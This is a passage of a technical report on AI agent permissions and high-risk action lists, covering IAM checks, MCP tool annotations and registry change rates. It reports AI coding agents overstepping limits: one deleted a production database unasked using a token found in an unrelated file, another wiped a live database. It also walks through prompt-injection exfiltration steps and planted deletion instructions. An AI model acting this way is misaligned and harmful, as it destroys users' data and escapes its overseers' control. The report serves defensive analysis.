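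An arrow can also show a route that is actually blocked. The roles' own policies may allow the route while a rule for the whole organisation, or one on the resource itself, blocks it, as Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* points out. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) describes a commercial tool that evaluates six types of policy together for this reason. At launch it covered only the services that SpecterOps most often exploits in its own tests, which is a sensible place to start.

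An agent's calculated reach includes permissions it has never used. It is still the right thing to compare with the high-risk list because, as described earlier, agents sometimes use powerful tools they don't need.

### Checking a new policy against the old one

IAM Access Analyzer, AWS's tool for examining permissions, offers a narrower automated check when someone edits a policy. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) announced the check. Security teams can automatically approve policies that meet their standards and focus on the rest. This could reduce the approval fatigue described earlier by showing people fewer harmless changes.

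The check compares the meaning of two policies instead of their text. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* explains that it translates each policy into logical statements and uses a mathematical solver to find out whether the new one allows anything the old one did not. A policy passes if an engineer only rearranges it, but fails if the engineer shortens "reports/\*" to "report\*", because the new pattern also matches a folder called "report-salaries". In the rare cases where the solver can't determine the answer, the check fails and a person has to review the policy.

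A company can also enforce part of its high-risk list by checking each agent's policy against a list of forbidden permissions. It could forbid PassRole, CreateAccessKey and AddUserToGroup, however AWS labels them, and reject any policy that contains any of them.

The checks analyze only the policies that a customer submits, without information about which roles exist in the account or what those roles can do. Suppose an agent's role already has PassRole in one policy and an engineer adds "launch server" in another. The check will report the new access, but not that the two permissions together could make the agent an administrator, so a reviewer may approve what looks like a routine request for servers.

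The check can also miss access that grows when the customer edits nothing. In the console, it is an optional step that someone runs while editing a policy, and AWS charges for each check, according to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*. AWS may revise ReadOnlyAccess or add an operation that an existing wildcard covers. In the wildcard case, even a later check would pass, because the old and new policies are identical.

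Customers can partly make up for this for policies that AWS maintains, because AWS publishes every change to them. A company could save each version of ReadOnlyAccess and run the check whenever a new one appears. In February 2020 this would have flagged the new access to Config, but someone would still have had to know that Config's records contained the policies the company was trying to hide.

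## The PocketOS deletion: a destructive operation reached through an unguarded path

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database (the live one that customers use) of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The agent made a single request using a token from one of the company's files, and the hosting provider carried it out immediately. If someone had deleted the same data through the provider's website, the company would have had 48 hours to undo it.

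### Which accounts to trust

The founder, Crane, described the incident the next day on the social network X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Abdelwahab, an employee of the provider, Railway, replied for the company within days in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. According to both accounts, the agent used a Railway token and made a single deletion request.

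Some later accounts wrongly describe the deletion of the backups as a separate step. In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), the agent finds an AWS key, deletes the database, and then looks for the backups and deletes those too. There was no second request, so an approval gate would have had only one chance to stop the agent.

### From a staging task to a deleted volume

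The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some credentials didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. According to Crane, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk where a service keeps its data. It then searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

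PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line tool. But the token was account-scoped, which Abdelwahab describes as the broadest access Railway offers, covering every workspace the user belongs to. Unlike the Google keys described earlier, it had this access from the start. Crane says Railway gave no warning about the token's broad access when PocketOS created it.

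The agent sent the token and a volume's ID to Railway's API with the operation "volumeDelete". Crane puts the whole deletion at nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That mistake is plausible because Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", the volume in one particular environment, and the request named only a volume. Still, a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence because, as commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News pointed out, the model produces a plausible answer after the event, which may not describe what caused the action.

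The accounts also leave open whether the agent should have been able to act at all. In a later post, quoted in the same discussion, Crane wrote that Cursor was in "plan mode", which Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves a plan. Some commenters doubted Crane's claim. If it is true, an approval gate was in place and failed.

### The backups and the recovery

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, as described in Railway's documentation ("Wiping a volume deletes all backups"). The newest usable copy Crane could find was at least three months old, and PocketOS restored it. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

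Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site. Its chief executive and Crane both told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that Railway used them to restore the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of the two men speaking. Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained, but that probably describes the situation before Sunday's restore. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, and Crane publicly confirmed the recovery.

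Other customers couldn't count on the same recovery. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same operation, and asked for any copy Railway might have. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and didn't mention disaster backups.

### One operation with different safeguards

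Railway had already built a much safer way to delete a volume. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes what happened when someone used the dashboard, Railway's website for managing services:

1. The dashboard held the deletion as a staged change, which the user could review or discard.
2. When the user applied it, Railway checked that the user was an administrator and asked for a second proof of identity if the account had one set up.
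3. Railway marked the volume for deletion and emailed the administrators.
4. It waited 48 hours for someone to cancel, and only then destroyed the data.

The code published with that post defaulted to the less reversible option. It deleted the volume immediately if a request didn't ask for a delay or lacked the user or change record needed to schedule one.

| Path | Checks before deletion | Time to undo it |
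|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Staged change, administrator role, second proof of identity if set up | 48 hours |
| API, up to the incident | A valid token with enough access | None |
| API, after the fix | A valid token with enough access | 48 hours |

Railway's command-line tool is a third path. The code for version 5.6.1 includes a confirmation prompt and a two-factor check. But its help text also shows a deletion with a "--yes" option, which an agent can add as easily as a person can, and which presumably answers the prompt in advance.

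Railway's own agent stages its changes too. In May a customer posted that the agent had erased a production volume (danniel-porto (2026), in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed a staged deletion that had been discarded, so it had never taken effect. The agent had apparently made a similar bad suggestion, but because its changes were staged, the suggestion alone could not delete anything.

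The type of credential also matters. In the forum thread *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, brezzy1337 asks why Railway kept refusing a request to delete a service. An employee explained that the request used an OAuth token, whose scopes Railway checks. A personal token would have bypassed that check.

A high-risk list therefore needs more than one entry for "delete volume". An administrator who tried it in the dashboard could reasonably have recorded it as recoverable for 48 hours, which was true for staff using the website but not for an agent with a token. Once Railway made one path safer, the operation's name was no longer a reliable guide to its risk.

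### What Railway fixed and what it left

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that API deletions now had the same 48-hour delay. Abdelwahab says Railway also delays deleting the backups.

Wiping a volume, a closely related operation, remained dangerous after the fix. On 7 May another customer replaced a production volume and lost its data. The reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) was that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped it. Before the PocketOS incident, tlonny had already asked for protection against this in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. In August 2026 Railway's documentation still stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. A company that lowered its risk rating for "delete" after the fix should have kept its rating for "wipe" unchanged.

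Railway's tokens also remained broad. Railway's *Public API* describes project tokens that work in only one environment, so Crane's claim that every token is "effectively root" goes too far. But none of the token types Abdelwahab lists for customers' own scripts is limited to particular operations, such as changing domains. In August a user who wanted a read-only token for an agent learned that Railway had none (dimau, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*). The reply suggested telling the agent to ask first, the kind of safeguard that had failed in April.

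Other providers offer finer control. DigitalOcean's *Scopes for API Tokens* lists permissions for individual types of resource and action. DigitalOcean also offers two broad scopes that expand automatically as it adds operations, so a customer who doesn't want a token to gain permissions later has to choose the narrow ones.

### Delay as an alternative to approval

Crane wanted every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggested typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. But an agent can type the name. Several Hacker News commenters made the same objection to any confirmation inside the API, since an agent would just send the second request too. Requiring approval through a message to a person's phone would be a stronger safeguard, but it would stop the scheduled scripts that delete old test data every night and add to the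 approval fatigue described earlier.

A delay avoids both problems because scripts keep running and nobody has to answer a prompt. A person is needed only when something has gone wrong. A delay would have worked well for PocketOS, where Crane was contacting Railway's executives within ten minutes. It suits deletion in particular because a provider can make data inaccessible first and destroy it later, but it can't recall data that an agent has already sent to a stranger.

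A waiting period has limits even for deletion. The live service may still go down, and someone has to notice the deletion before the period ends, which is less likely with an archive that staff open twice a year. Restoring the data can also be difficult. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, one customer reattached a deleted volume and still couldn't access the data. The delay also offers less protection if it can easily be ended early. Railway's published code accepts signals that cancel or override the waiting period, so customers would want to know whether an agent's token can send one.

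On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, a 48-hour window moves the operation only from R4 to R3 if a human must restore the data, so the agent would still have to ask for approval. A company might reasonably relax that requirement for test volumes, but both the window and the approval requirement make sense for a production database.

### Which cause mattered most

Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab points to the agent's judgement, the token and the old API behaviour, while many Hacker News commenters blame Crane. It helps to consider, for each cause, what would have happened if only that cause had been different.

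A more careful agent would have asked first and prevented the loss. But better agents would not have removed the danger, since antjanlaban's similar loss is described as an ordinary human mistake. The written rules were also narrower than Crane suggests. The rule the agent quoted prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands", which act on a project's code history, and did not mention volumes. It was a sort of high-risk list, but it covered the wrong operations, so the agent had to extend it to volumes by analogy.

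Without that token, the agent could not have carried out the deletion unless it found another. Narrowing the token's permissions might not have prevented the deletion, since a token for managing production domains would presumably still need access to production. Keeping the token out of files the agent could read would have been safer.

**The missing delay.** The agent would still have deleted the volume, but PocketOS could have restored it that afternoon.

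A recent backup with another provider would have reduced the data loss from three months to perhaps a day, but it would not have prevented the outage.

The missing delay best explains why a bad decision became a weekend-long crisis. Adding the delay protected every Railway customer without anyone having to predict what an agent would do. PocketOS couldn't make that change itself, but it could have moved the token and kept a separate backup.

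Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a similar case from July 2026, retelling a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5, which had direct access to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran "migrate diff", a command in Prisma, a tool for managing database structure. The command uses a scratch database that Prisma empties first, and the agent had given it the live one. This reset all 22 tables, and backups saved only part of the data. As at PocketOS, the agent could reach production, confused it with something disposable, and met no check before the damage. This time, however, the developer had granted the access deliberately, and the danger was in an argument to a command that a list might well rate as read-only, since its name suggests a harmless comparison. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your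 Production Database*, calls such wipes tool failures and says Prisma 8 removes both the scratch database and the reset command. Like Railway's delay, this remedy is a change the publisher made to its own product.

### Would a current high-risk list have caught it?

A current list would have had the right entry for "volumeDelete". The operation was not new, and Railway's API documentation clearly described it as permanent. But the agent called it with curl, a general-purpose program for sending web requests. A gate that checks tools by name would have identified the call only as a shell command. It could search commands for the word "volumeDelete", but it would miss the request if the agent put it in a script. The rule is more dependable when enforced on Railway's servers, which receive every request, or through the token's permissions.

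A list of credentials would have been more useful to PocketOS. Its entry for this token would have read something like "made for domains; can delete any volume in the account", which is alarming enough to prompt someone to move or replace the token. To write that entry, someone would have had to find the token on the developer's machine and check what it could do instead of relying on its intended purpose.

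The list would also have been wrong from the first day if PocketOS had rated volume deletion as recoverable because Railway was taking backups. Testing deletion and restore on a spare volume through the API would have exposed the mistake.

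## MCP annotations: risk labels written by the tool's publisher

Railway's documentation correctly described "volumeDelete" as permanent, but an approval gate can't easily act on a sentence in a manual. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), publishers can put this kind of warning in annotations, which are labels on tools that an agent platform can read automatically. Each publisher labels its own tools, and MCP has no step for anyone else to check the labels.

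### The four hints

MCP added annotations in March 2025. Four of them describe a tool's behaviour. Each is a yes-or-no value that the publisher may leave out, so the MCP schema reference defines what a platform should assume when one is missing. The uses in the last column come from MCP's March 2026 blog post.

| Hint | Meaning when true | If missing | What a platform can do when true |
|---|---|---|---|
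| Read-only | The tool does not change its environment | False | Skip the approval prompt |
| Destructive | The tool may do more than add things, for example delete or overwrite | True | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does | True | Treat the output as possibly hostile |

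The destructive and idempotent hints have a meaning only when the tool is not read-only.

MCP's definition of "destructive" is narrower than the everyday meaning. Sending an email adds a message and overwrites nothing, so a publisher can truthfully label "send email" as non-destructive, even though Waghmare and Sufi class it as irreversible. It is unclear how the definition applies to a payment. A company therefore shouldn't use the destructive hint as a risk rating in its high-risk list.

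Reading two hints together helps. If a tool isn't read-only, Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, lets it run without a prompt only if its publisher has labelled it both non-destructive and closed-world. An accurately labelled email tool would still need approval because it would be marked open-world.

### Why an unlabelled tool counts as dangerous

A platform that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as able to destroy data and contact outsiders. The publisher may have left out the labels because the tool is harmless, or may never have thought about them, and the platform has no way to distinguish the two cases. The defaults are cautious because an unnecessary confirmation prompt does less harm than a lost database.

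The default also helps keep the list of high-risk actions current as products change. If a publisher adds a tool and forgets the labels, the tool starts out gated as high-risk.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that a person be able to deny tool calls, but it doesn't require any particular way of asking. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 41 popular open-source products (25 applications and 16 development kits for building agents). By default, 32 of them, including 16 of the applications, didn't require approval for an ordinary tool call. On 39 of the 41, labelling a tool destructive made no difference, because the platform either asked for approval anyway or ignored the label.

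They also tested live agents on a server whose tool for deleting notes was labelled destructive but had no other safeguard. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete an old draft, but the returned list contained a planted instruction to delete some tax records too. Across 400 runs with five inexpensive models and four development kits, the models attempted the extra deletion 180 times. Every attempt succeeded, so the only protection was the model's own judgement, which varied widely. One model never tried the deletion, and another tried it in all 80 of its runs.

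Some publishers assume that the platform will require confirmation before a destructive action. Yao and colleagues cite a server for the mapping program QGIS that skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". They estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server.

To measure the combined effect, they paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run without enforced approval. That share would fall to 5.4% if every application required approval unless a label marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive.

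However, adopting the default would lead to many more prompts. Among tools that the researchers' automated search wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which the user must answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Given the approval fatigue described earlier, users might soon turn prompts off if a platform adopted the default without better labels.

These percentages are based on pairs of tools and applications, so an obscure application counts as much as a popular one. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the unapproved share from 60.7% to 47.5%.

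### What use is a label that nobody can trust?

When developers reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the labels would be very useful if platforms could trust them, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". A malicious publisher can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and an honest one can forget to update the label when the code changes.

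Basil Hosmer, who had written the proposal, took the stricter view that platforms should ignore every annotation from a server they don't trust, even the tool's display title.

As a compromise, the developers called every annotation a hint and told platforms to distrust hints by default, but allowed a platform that knows a server well to rely on its hints. The schema reference is still closer to Hosmer's view, since it states that platforms should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

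The cautious defaults make Spahr-Summers's question harder to answer. A platform that follows them already treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, so an accurate "destructive" label doesn't change how it treats the tool. Only a label that makes the tool look safer does, and a dishonest publisher would want to fake that kind of label.

By contrast, on a platform that normally runs everything without asking, a destructive label could add a prompt. The platform could accept that label from anyone, because the worst result of a false label would be an unnecessary question. The 32 products without an approval step could use destructive labels this way without first solving the trust problem.

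A company has good reason to trust the labels on an MCP server it runs itself, but much less reason to trust those on a server an employee found online. According to the blog post, most platforms don't make this distinction and treat installing a server as a sign of trust. But people install a server because they want its tools, and few will have compared its labels with its code.

### How many tools have labels, and how many labels are right

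In July, Trofimov and Novikov requested the tool lists of all the online servers in MCP's official registry and received 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers (*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, 2026). Afsar tested a random sample of 400 servers that run on the user's computer, of which 195 started, and compared them with a hand-picked set of well-known servers (*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, 2026).

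| Sample | Tools with no labels |
|---|---|
| Online servers, all | 26.0% |
| Online servers, without the largest publisher | 47.2% |
| Local servers, random sample | 58.8% |
| Hand-picked servers | 41.5% |

One publisher supplied 45% of the online tools and filled in all four hints on each, mostly from a template, so the 26% figure is weak evidence about other publishers. A fairer summary is that roughly half of tools have no labels.

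In Afsar's random sample, 72 servers labelled every tool, 122 labelled none, and no server labelled only some. A customer administrator can therefore often tell from one look at a server's tool list whether its labels will help.

Trofimov and Novikov found that only 3.1% of tools had a label declaring a destructive operation. The MCP project's own demonstration server had labels on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when the project accepted a change by olaservo (2026), *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, that labelled all of them.

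Both surveys recorded what publishers declared without testing the tools, so they can't show how many labels are accurate. Yao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, because the 5.4% of pairs that would still escape approval involve destructive tools that publishers had labelled as safe. Including tools that the automated search missed raises this share to at least 10.6% across all 41 products. The error rate among labelled destructive tools must be higher, because the totals behind these percentages also include tools with no label.

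However, some of those labels may be correct under MCP's definition, which counts a tool as destructive only if it does more than add things. Yao and colleagues counted sending a message as destructive, and the language models they used to classify the tools also counted some reversible actions. The result still shows that a gate which accepts every "safe" label will miss some operations that most companies would want to approve first, though it doesn't show how often publishers lie or make mistakes.

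### How a read-only tool can become dangerous

Even an accurate label describes only one tool at a time. The developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Language models follow instructions in the text they read, and they can't reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. Someone who controls a single email or web page that the agent reads may therefore be able to direct it.

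The blog post uses an email-search tool to illustrate the problem. The details of the following version are invented.

A company connects its agent to a mail server with one tool, "search emails", which the publisher has accurately labelled read-only and open-world. The administrator lets the tool run without approval. The tool already provides two parts of the trifecta, since the mailbox contains private messages and messages from strangers. But the agent has no way to send anything out, so a malicious email can confuse it but can't make it leak data.

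Some months later an employee connects a second server, with a tool called "fetch web page". Its labels are also read-only and open-world, and also accurate. The theft then takes four steps:

1. An attacker emails the employee a message with hidden instructions to find a password-reset link and open a page on the attacker's website, with the link added to the address.
2. The employee asks the agent to summarise the day's mail, and the agent reads the message.
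3. The agent searches the mailbox for a reset link.
4. The agent fetches the attacker's page. The address contains the link, which the attacker reads in the website's log.

A platform that skips prompts for read-only tools would not ask the employee about any of these calls. The email tool's name, code and labels have not changed since the administrator reviewed it. Connecting the second server made the old rating wrong, so it should have triggered a review of both tools.

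A platform can't reliably recognise this situation from the existing hints. None of them marks private data, and the open-world hint covers both receiving content from strangers and sending data to them. A platform could ask for approval whenever an agent uses one open-world tool after another, but that would also interrupt ordinary web research.

In a similar attack, researchers put instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. An agent read them through an MCP calendar server and acted on them with a tool for running code on the user's computer. The blog post points out that an agent with unrestricted access to a command line has this weakness whether or not that access comes through MCP. But MCP makes it easier to combine the three parts by accident.

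### Proposals for more labels

By March 2026 developers had filed five proposals for new annotations or related features. The most relevant to the email example is Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) 1913, which staff at GitHub and OpenAI wrote after running MCP in their own products. It would label a tool's results as well as the tool itself. According to a summary in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, these labels would mark results as sensitive, private, from the open world or showing signs of malicious activity, and the sensitivity markers would last for the rest of the session. In the example, the search results could be marked as private and from outside, and the platform could then ask before fetching the web page.

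SEP-1862 deals with tools that do several things. A "manage files" tool that can both read and delete has to carry the deletion label even when it is only reading. Under the proposal, the platform would send the server the arguments of a planned call and receive labels for that call alone. This would reduce unnecessary prompts, but the platform would depend on the server's answer each time, and a dishonest server could change its answer from call to call.

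Neither proposal was part of the standard as of its latest release, on 28 July. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April, lists both as drafts, along with proposals for a fuller set of labels and for stating which models suit a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the July release, contains no changes to tool annotations. The list of changes Model Context Protocol has collected for the next version doesn't mention them either.

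The charter set up an interest group, led by people from GitHub and OpenAI, to consider the proposals together. The group can make recommendations but can't change the standard, and its charter didn't set a meeting schedule. In June its code repository, Model Context Protocol's *experimental-ext-tool-annotations* (2026), was still very small. An open pull request from kapil8811, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, would add sample code for the SEP-1913 labels. A company that needs to track private data in its agents' sessions shouldn't wait for a standard label.

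The July release requires a server to state how long platforms may reuse its tool list, including the risk labels, so that they don't have to request the list constantly. If a server sets this period to one day and then corrects a label, a platform that ignores change notices may keep using the old label for up to a day.

### Hints and contracts

The blog post proposes five questions for anyone who wants to add an annotation:

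- What would a platform do differently because of it?
- Is it useful even from an untrusted server?
- Could a custom data field, which MCP already allows, do the job?
- Does it help a platform judge tools in combination?
- Is it a hint or a contract?

The last question matters most for a high-risk list. A hint informs a decision and should remain useful even if some publishers get it wrong, while a contract is an enforced guarantee. According to the post, if a label is valuable only when it is true, the guarantee should come from the permission system, the connection or the environment where the tool runs.

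By that test, the read-only hint is hard to rely on, because its main use is to skip an approval prompt and a single false label can let a destructive call through. According to the post, a platform can't act on this hint when it comes from an untrusted server.

A company can often enforce what a label only hints at by limiting the tool's credential. If the mail tool's token has only a "read mail" scope, the mail service will refuse a deletion even when the label is wrong. For the lethal trifecta, a network rule that lets the agent reach only approved websites would block the attacker's page, whatever labels the two tools have. According to a description of the Model Context Protocol security group's scope, the standard's developers similarly plan to enforce security decisions during an agent's run mainly through interceptors, components that can inspect and block messages between platform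 and server.

### Using labels to keep a list current

Labels are more useful for deciding what to review than for deciding what to allow. When a new tool appears, its labels can supply a draft rating, and a tool without labels can require approval until it is reviewed. A company can also save the labels at each review and compare them with the current ones. A tool that has lost its read-only label needs a new rating. One that has gained the label deserves at least as much attention, because the change may remove an approval prompt. Software can also easily flag conflicts, such as a read-only label on a tool called "delete contact".

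The company still has to record itself how sensitive the data is, whether money is involved, and whether anyone can undo the action, since no current hint covers these.

Publishers can make labels less likely to go out of date. StackOne, which sells ready-made connections between agents and business software, records one effect (read, write, delete, search or execute) for each operation and calculates most of the hints from it. Its developers then maintain one field per operation, but if they change the code and forget to update that field, several hints can become wrong at once. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that publishers update a tool's description together with its code and check that the two match before each release. The same check could cover labels.

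A third party could also verify the labels. Stacklok (2026), which runs a curated registry of MCP servers, proposes comparing labels with source code before accepting a server, so that customers can rely on the labels in their approval rules. Its post first presents this as a next step but later describes the labels in its registry as already verified, so customers should ask whether the checks are already in place. Such a check would address Spahr-Summers's objection more directly than any new label, but it applies only to the version the reviewer examined.

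## MCP registries: how fast tools change after review

A publisher can release a new version of a tool the day after a reviewer checks its code and labels. How often that happens determines how often a company has to review the tool again. Four studies from 2026 report rates ranging from 3% in a month to 55% over a server's lifetime. They measured different things, and only one tested what tools do.

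### What the registry records

The official MCP registry is a public catalogue where publishers list their servers. Model Context Protocol describes it as "a metadata catalog, not a package registry", because the code is hosted elsewhere. An entry gives the server's name, a description of at most 100 characters, and the location of its code package or its web address. According to the registry's FAQ, publishers can't edit a published version of an entry, so they submit a new version.

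The registry entry does not list the server's tools. A platform can get the tool definitions (each tool's name, description and input schema) only by connecting to the server. For example, a mail server's entry might read "Search and manage your email". The publisher could add a "delete mailbox" tool and change "archive" so that it erases old messages, and that description would still fit. If the publisher hosts the server, the whole entry can stay the same, including the version number.

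### Four measurements

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 copies of the registry saved over 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) used a single copy from August to compare each entry's versions since September 2025.

The other two studies ran the servers. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the tools in old and new releases downloaded from npm, a public store of JavaScript packages. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded how tools answered a set of inputs, then repeated those inputs eleven times over eleven weeks.

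| Study | What it compared | Sample | Period | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharti | Whole registry entry | 19,099 servers | 30 days | 11.9% |
| Bharti | Description in the entry | 19,099 servers | 30 days | 3.3% |
| Kraishan | Description, packages and web addresses | 8,900 servers with two or more versions | Up to 11 months | 51.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tool definitions | Original tools of 515 servers | First release to latest | 54.6% |
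| Chen and colleagues | Answers from running tools | 59 tools on 16 servers | 11 weeks | 7 of 59 |

Most of the gap between Bharti and Kraishan comes from the choice of servers. Kraishan left out servers with only one version, since there was nothing to compare. The 4,547 servers that changed make up 51.1% of those with more than one version, but only 21% of the whole registry. Bharti found that roughly 19% of entries changed within 89 days. The 21% and 19% figures are close, although Kraishan covered a longer period and Bharti counted any change, even a new version number.

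Kraishan also reports that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers changed silently, meaning that the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. This figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts every rewritten description, including one with a corrected typo, and 36.4% of the servers had a rewritten description.

The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Most of these moves are probably routine, as Kraishan accepts, but a hijacked server would look the same in the registry. Kraishan recommends that platforms record the approved host and alert the user if it changes.

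Liu and colleagues' figure of 54.6% is the highest partly because they set no time limit. They compared the first and latest versions of each server, which had 18 versions on average, and counted every tool that differed in any way. By the latest version, publishers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn 22.1%. The most common change was a reworded description. Publishers also often added tools, but the figure excludes additions, which matter at least as much to a list of high-risk actions.

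Chen and colleagues chose well-known servers and called only read-only tools, so the seven changes they found don't give a rate for MCP as a whole. But theirs is the only one of the four studies that could detect a change in behaviour. The registry doesn't record tool definitions or what the tools do, so neither Bharti nor Kraishan could tell whether a tool had become more dangerous. About three quarters of the entries Bharti followed never changed, but Bharti warns against assuming those servers are safe to leave unchecked.

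Bharti's data also end on the day of a major MCP release, as *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) points out, so they miss any wave of updates that followed.

### The compounding error

On a typical day, 1.465% of the entries in Bharti's data changed. It is tempting to work out from this how many would change in a month. If the chance were the same for every entry on every day, the share changed after 30 days would be:

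1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 = 0.358, or 35.8%

The measured share was 11.9%, a third of that. Over 89 days the formula gives 73.1%, against a measured share of roughly 19%.

The formula fails because the same servers change repeatedly. In a registry of 100 servers where one updates every day and the other 99 never do, the daily rate is 1%. The formula then predicts that 26% of the servers will have changed after 30 days, but only one will have. The real registry is less extreme, but the 15,805 changes Bharti counted came from 4,652 servers, or about 3.4 each, and the busiest 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes.

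A company needs the monthly share to estimate how many of its old reviews no longer match the current text, and the daily count to estimate the workload, because a server that changes five times may need five reviews.

In the first version of the paper, Bharti mistakenly used the monthly share to estimate that about 20 descriptions a day would need a new check. A direct count gave 38.7 a day, because the monthly share had left out repeat changes and servers that joined partway through.

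### Rechecking the servers that changed before

If a few servers make most of the changes, a company could save time by rechecking those most often. Bharti tested this by ranking servers by their changes in the first 44 or 60 days, then checking which ones changed afterwards. The top 5% included about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. That is about four times as many as a random 5% would include, but most of the servers that later changed were outside the top 5%.

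The ranking contains useful information. Among servers present from the start, 13.8% of those that changed their description in the first half of the period changed it again in the second, compared with 2.8% of the rest. But only 5% of servers changed their description in the first 44 days. Once a company has rechecked those, the ranking doesn't help it choose which of the others to recheck.

It also leaves out servers that didn't exist when the company drew it up, and these accounted for about half of later description changes. With these servers included, the top 5% covered only about one in ten of the servers whose descriptions changed.

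New servers also change most often. In a group that Bharti followed for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. A company in no hurry could wait a few weeks before reviewing a new server, which would make a second review less likely.

### Content binding

Content binding ties a review to the exact text that the reviewer read. It works like this:

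1. At the review, the platform puts the text into a standard form and calculates its hash, a short code that in practice changes whenever the text does.
2. The platform stores the hash with the risk rating.
3. Before relying on the rating, it calculates the hash of the current text.
4. If the two hashes differ, the rating lapses and the tool needs approval until someone reviews it again.

The third step must happen close to the time of use. A prototype described in *ToolContractGate* (2026) calculates its hashes only at start-up, so it misses any later edit until it reloads or restarts.

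Bharti runs a commercial scanner that rates MCP servers by their registry descriptions, and used it to show how reviews go out of date. Of 18,543 live ratings, 747 referred to a description that the publisher had since replaced. Only 13 of these had passed their expiry date, so expiry dates alone would have missed nearly all of them. About half were wrong from the start, because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. (Another 34 apparent mismatches were false alarms. The scanner had removed stray spaces before calculating its hashes, and the first check had not.)

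A hash doesn't help with a server that nobody has reviewed yet, so Bharti recommends combining content binding with a regular sweep of the whole catalogue. The table shows the estimated work, assuming each review takes ten minutes. The last column is for a company that uses 50 servers whose descriptions change at the registry's average rate.

| Policy | Reviews a day, whole registry | Reviewer hours a day | Hours a month for 50 servers |
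|---|---|---|---|
| Content binding | 38.7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Full sweep every month | About 630 | 105 | 8 |
| Full sweep every week | About 2,700 | 450 | 36 |

One person working every day could just about handle content binding for the entire registry. First reviews of new servers would take another 33 hours a day, since Afsar found that the registry grew by about 195 servers a day between 14 July and 22 August. An organisation that rates the whole registry would have to automate most of this work, but a company with 50 servers could check them all by hand each month.

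### Choosing which text to bind

The figures in the table are for registry descriptions, which contain little information about what an agent can do. A high-risk list should tie its ratings to the tool definitions, which change more often than the descriptions do.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, calculated how many approvals 604 releases of 39 MCP servers would have required. Binding approval to a tool's full definition would have required 2,004 new approvals of existing tools. Nearly all of these were for popular third-party servers, at an average of about eight per update. Every policy they tested would also have required approval for the 907 tools that publishers added.

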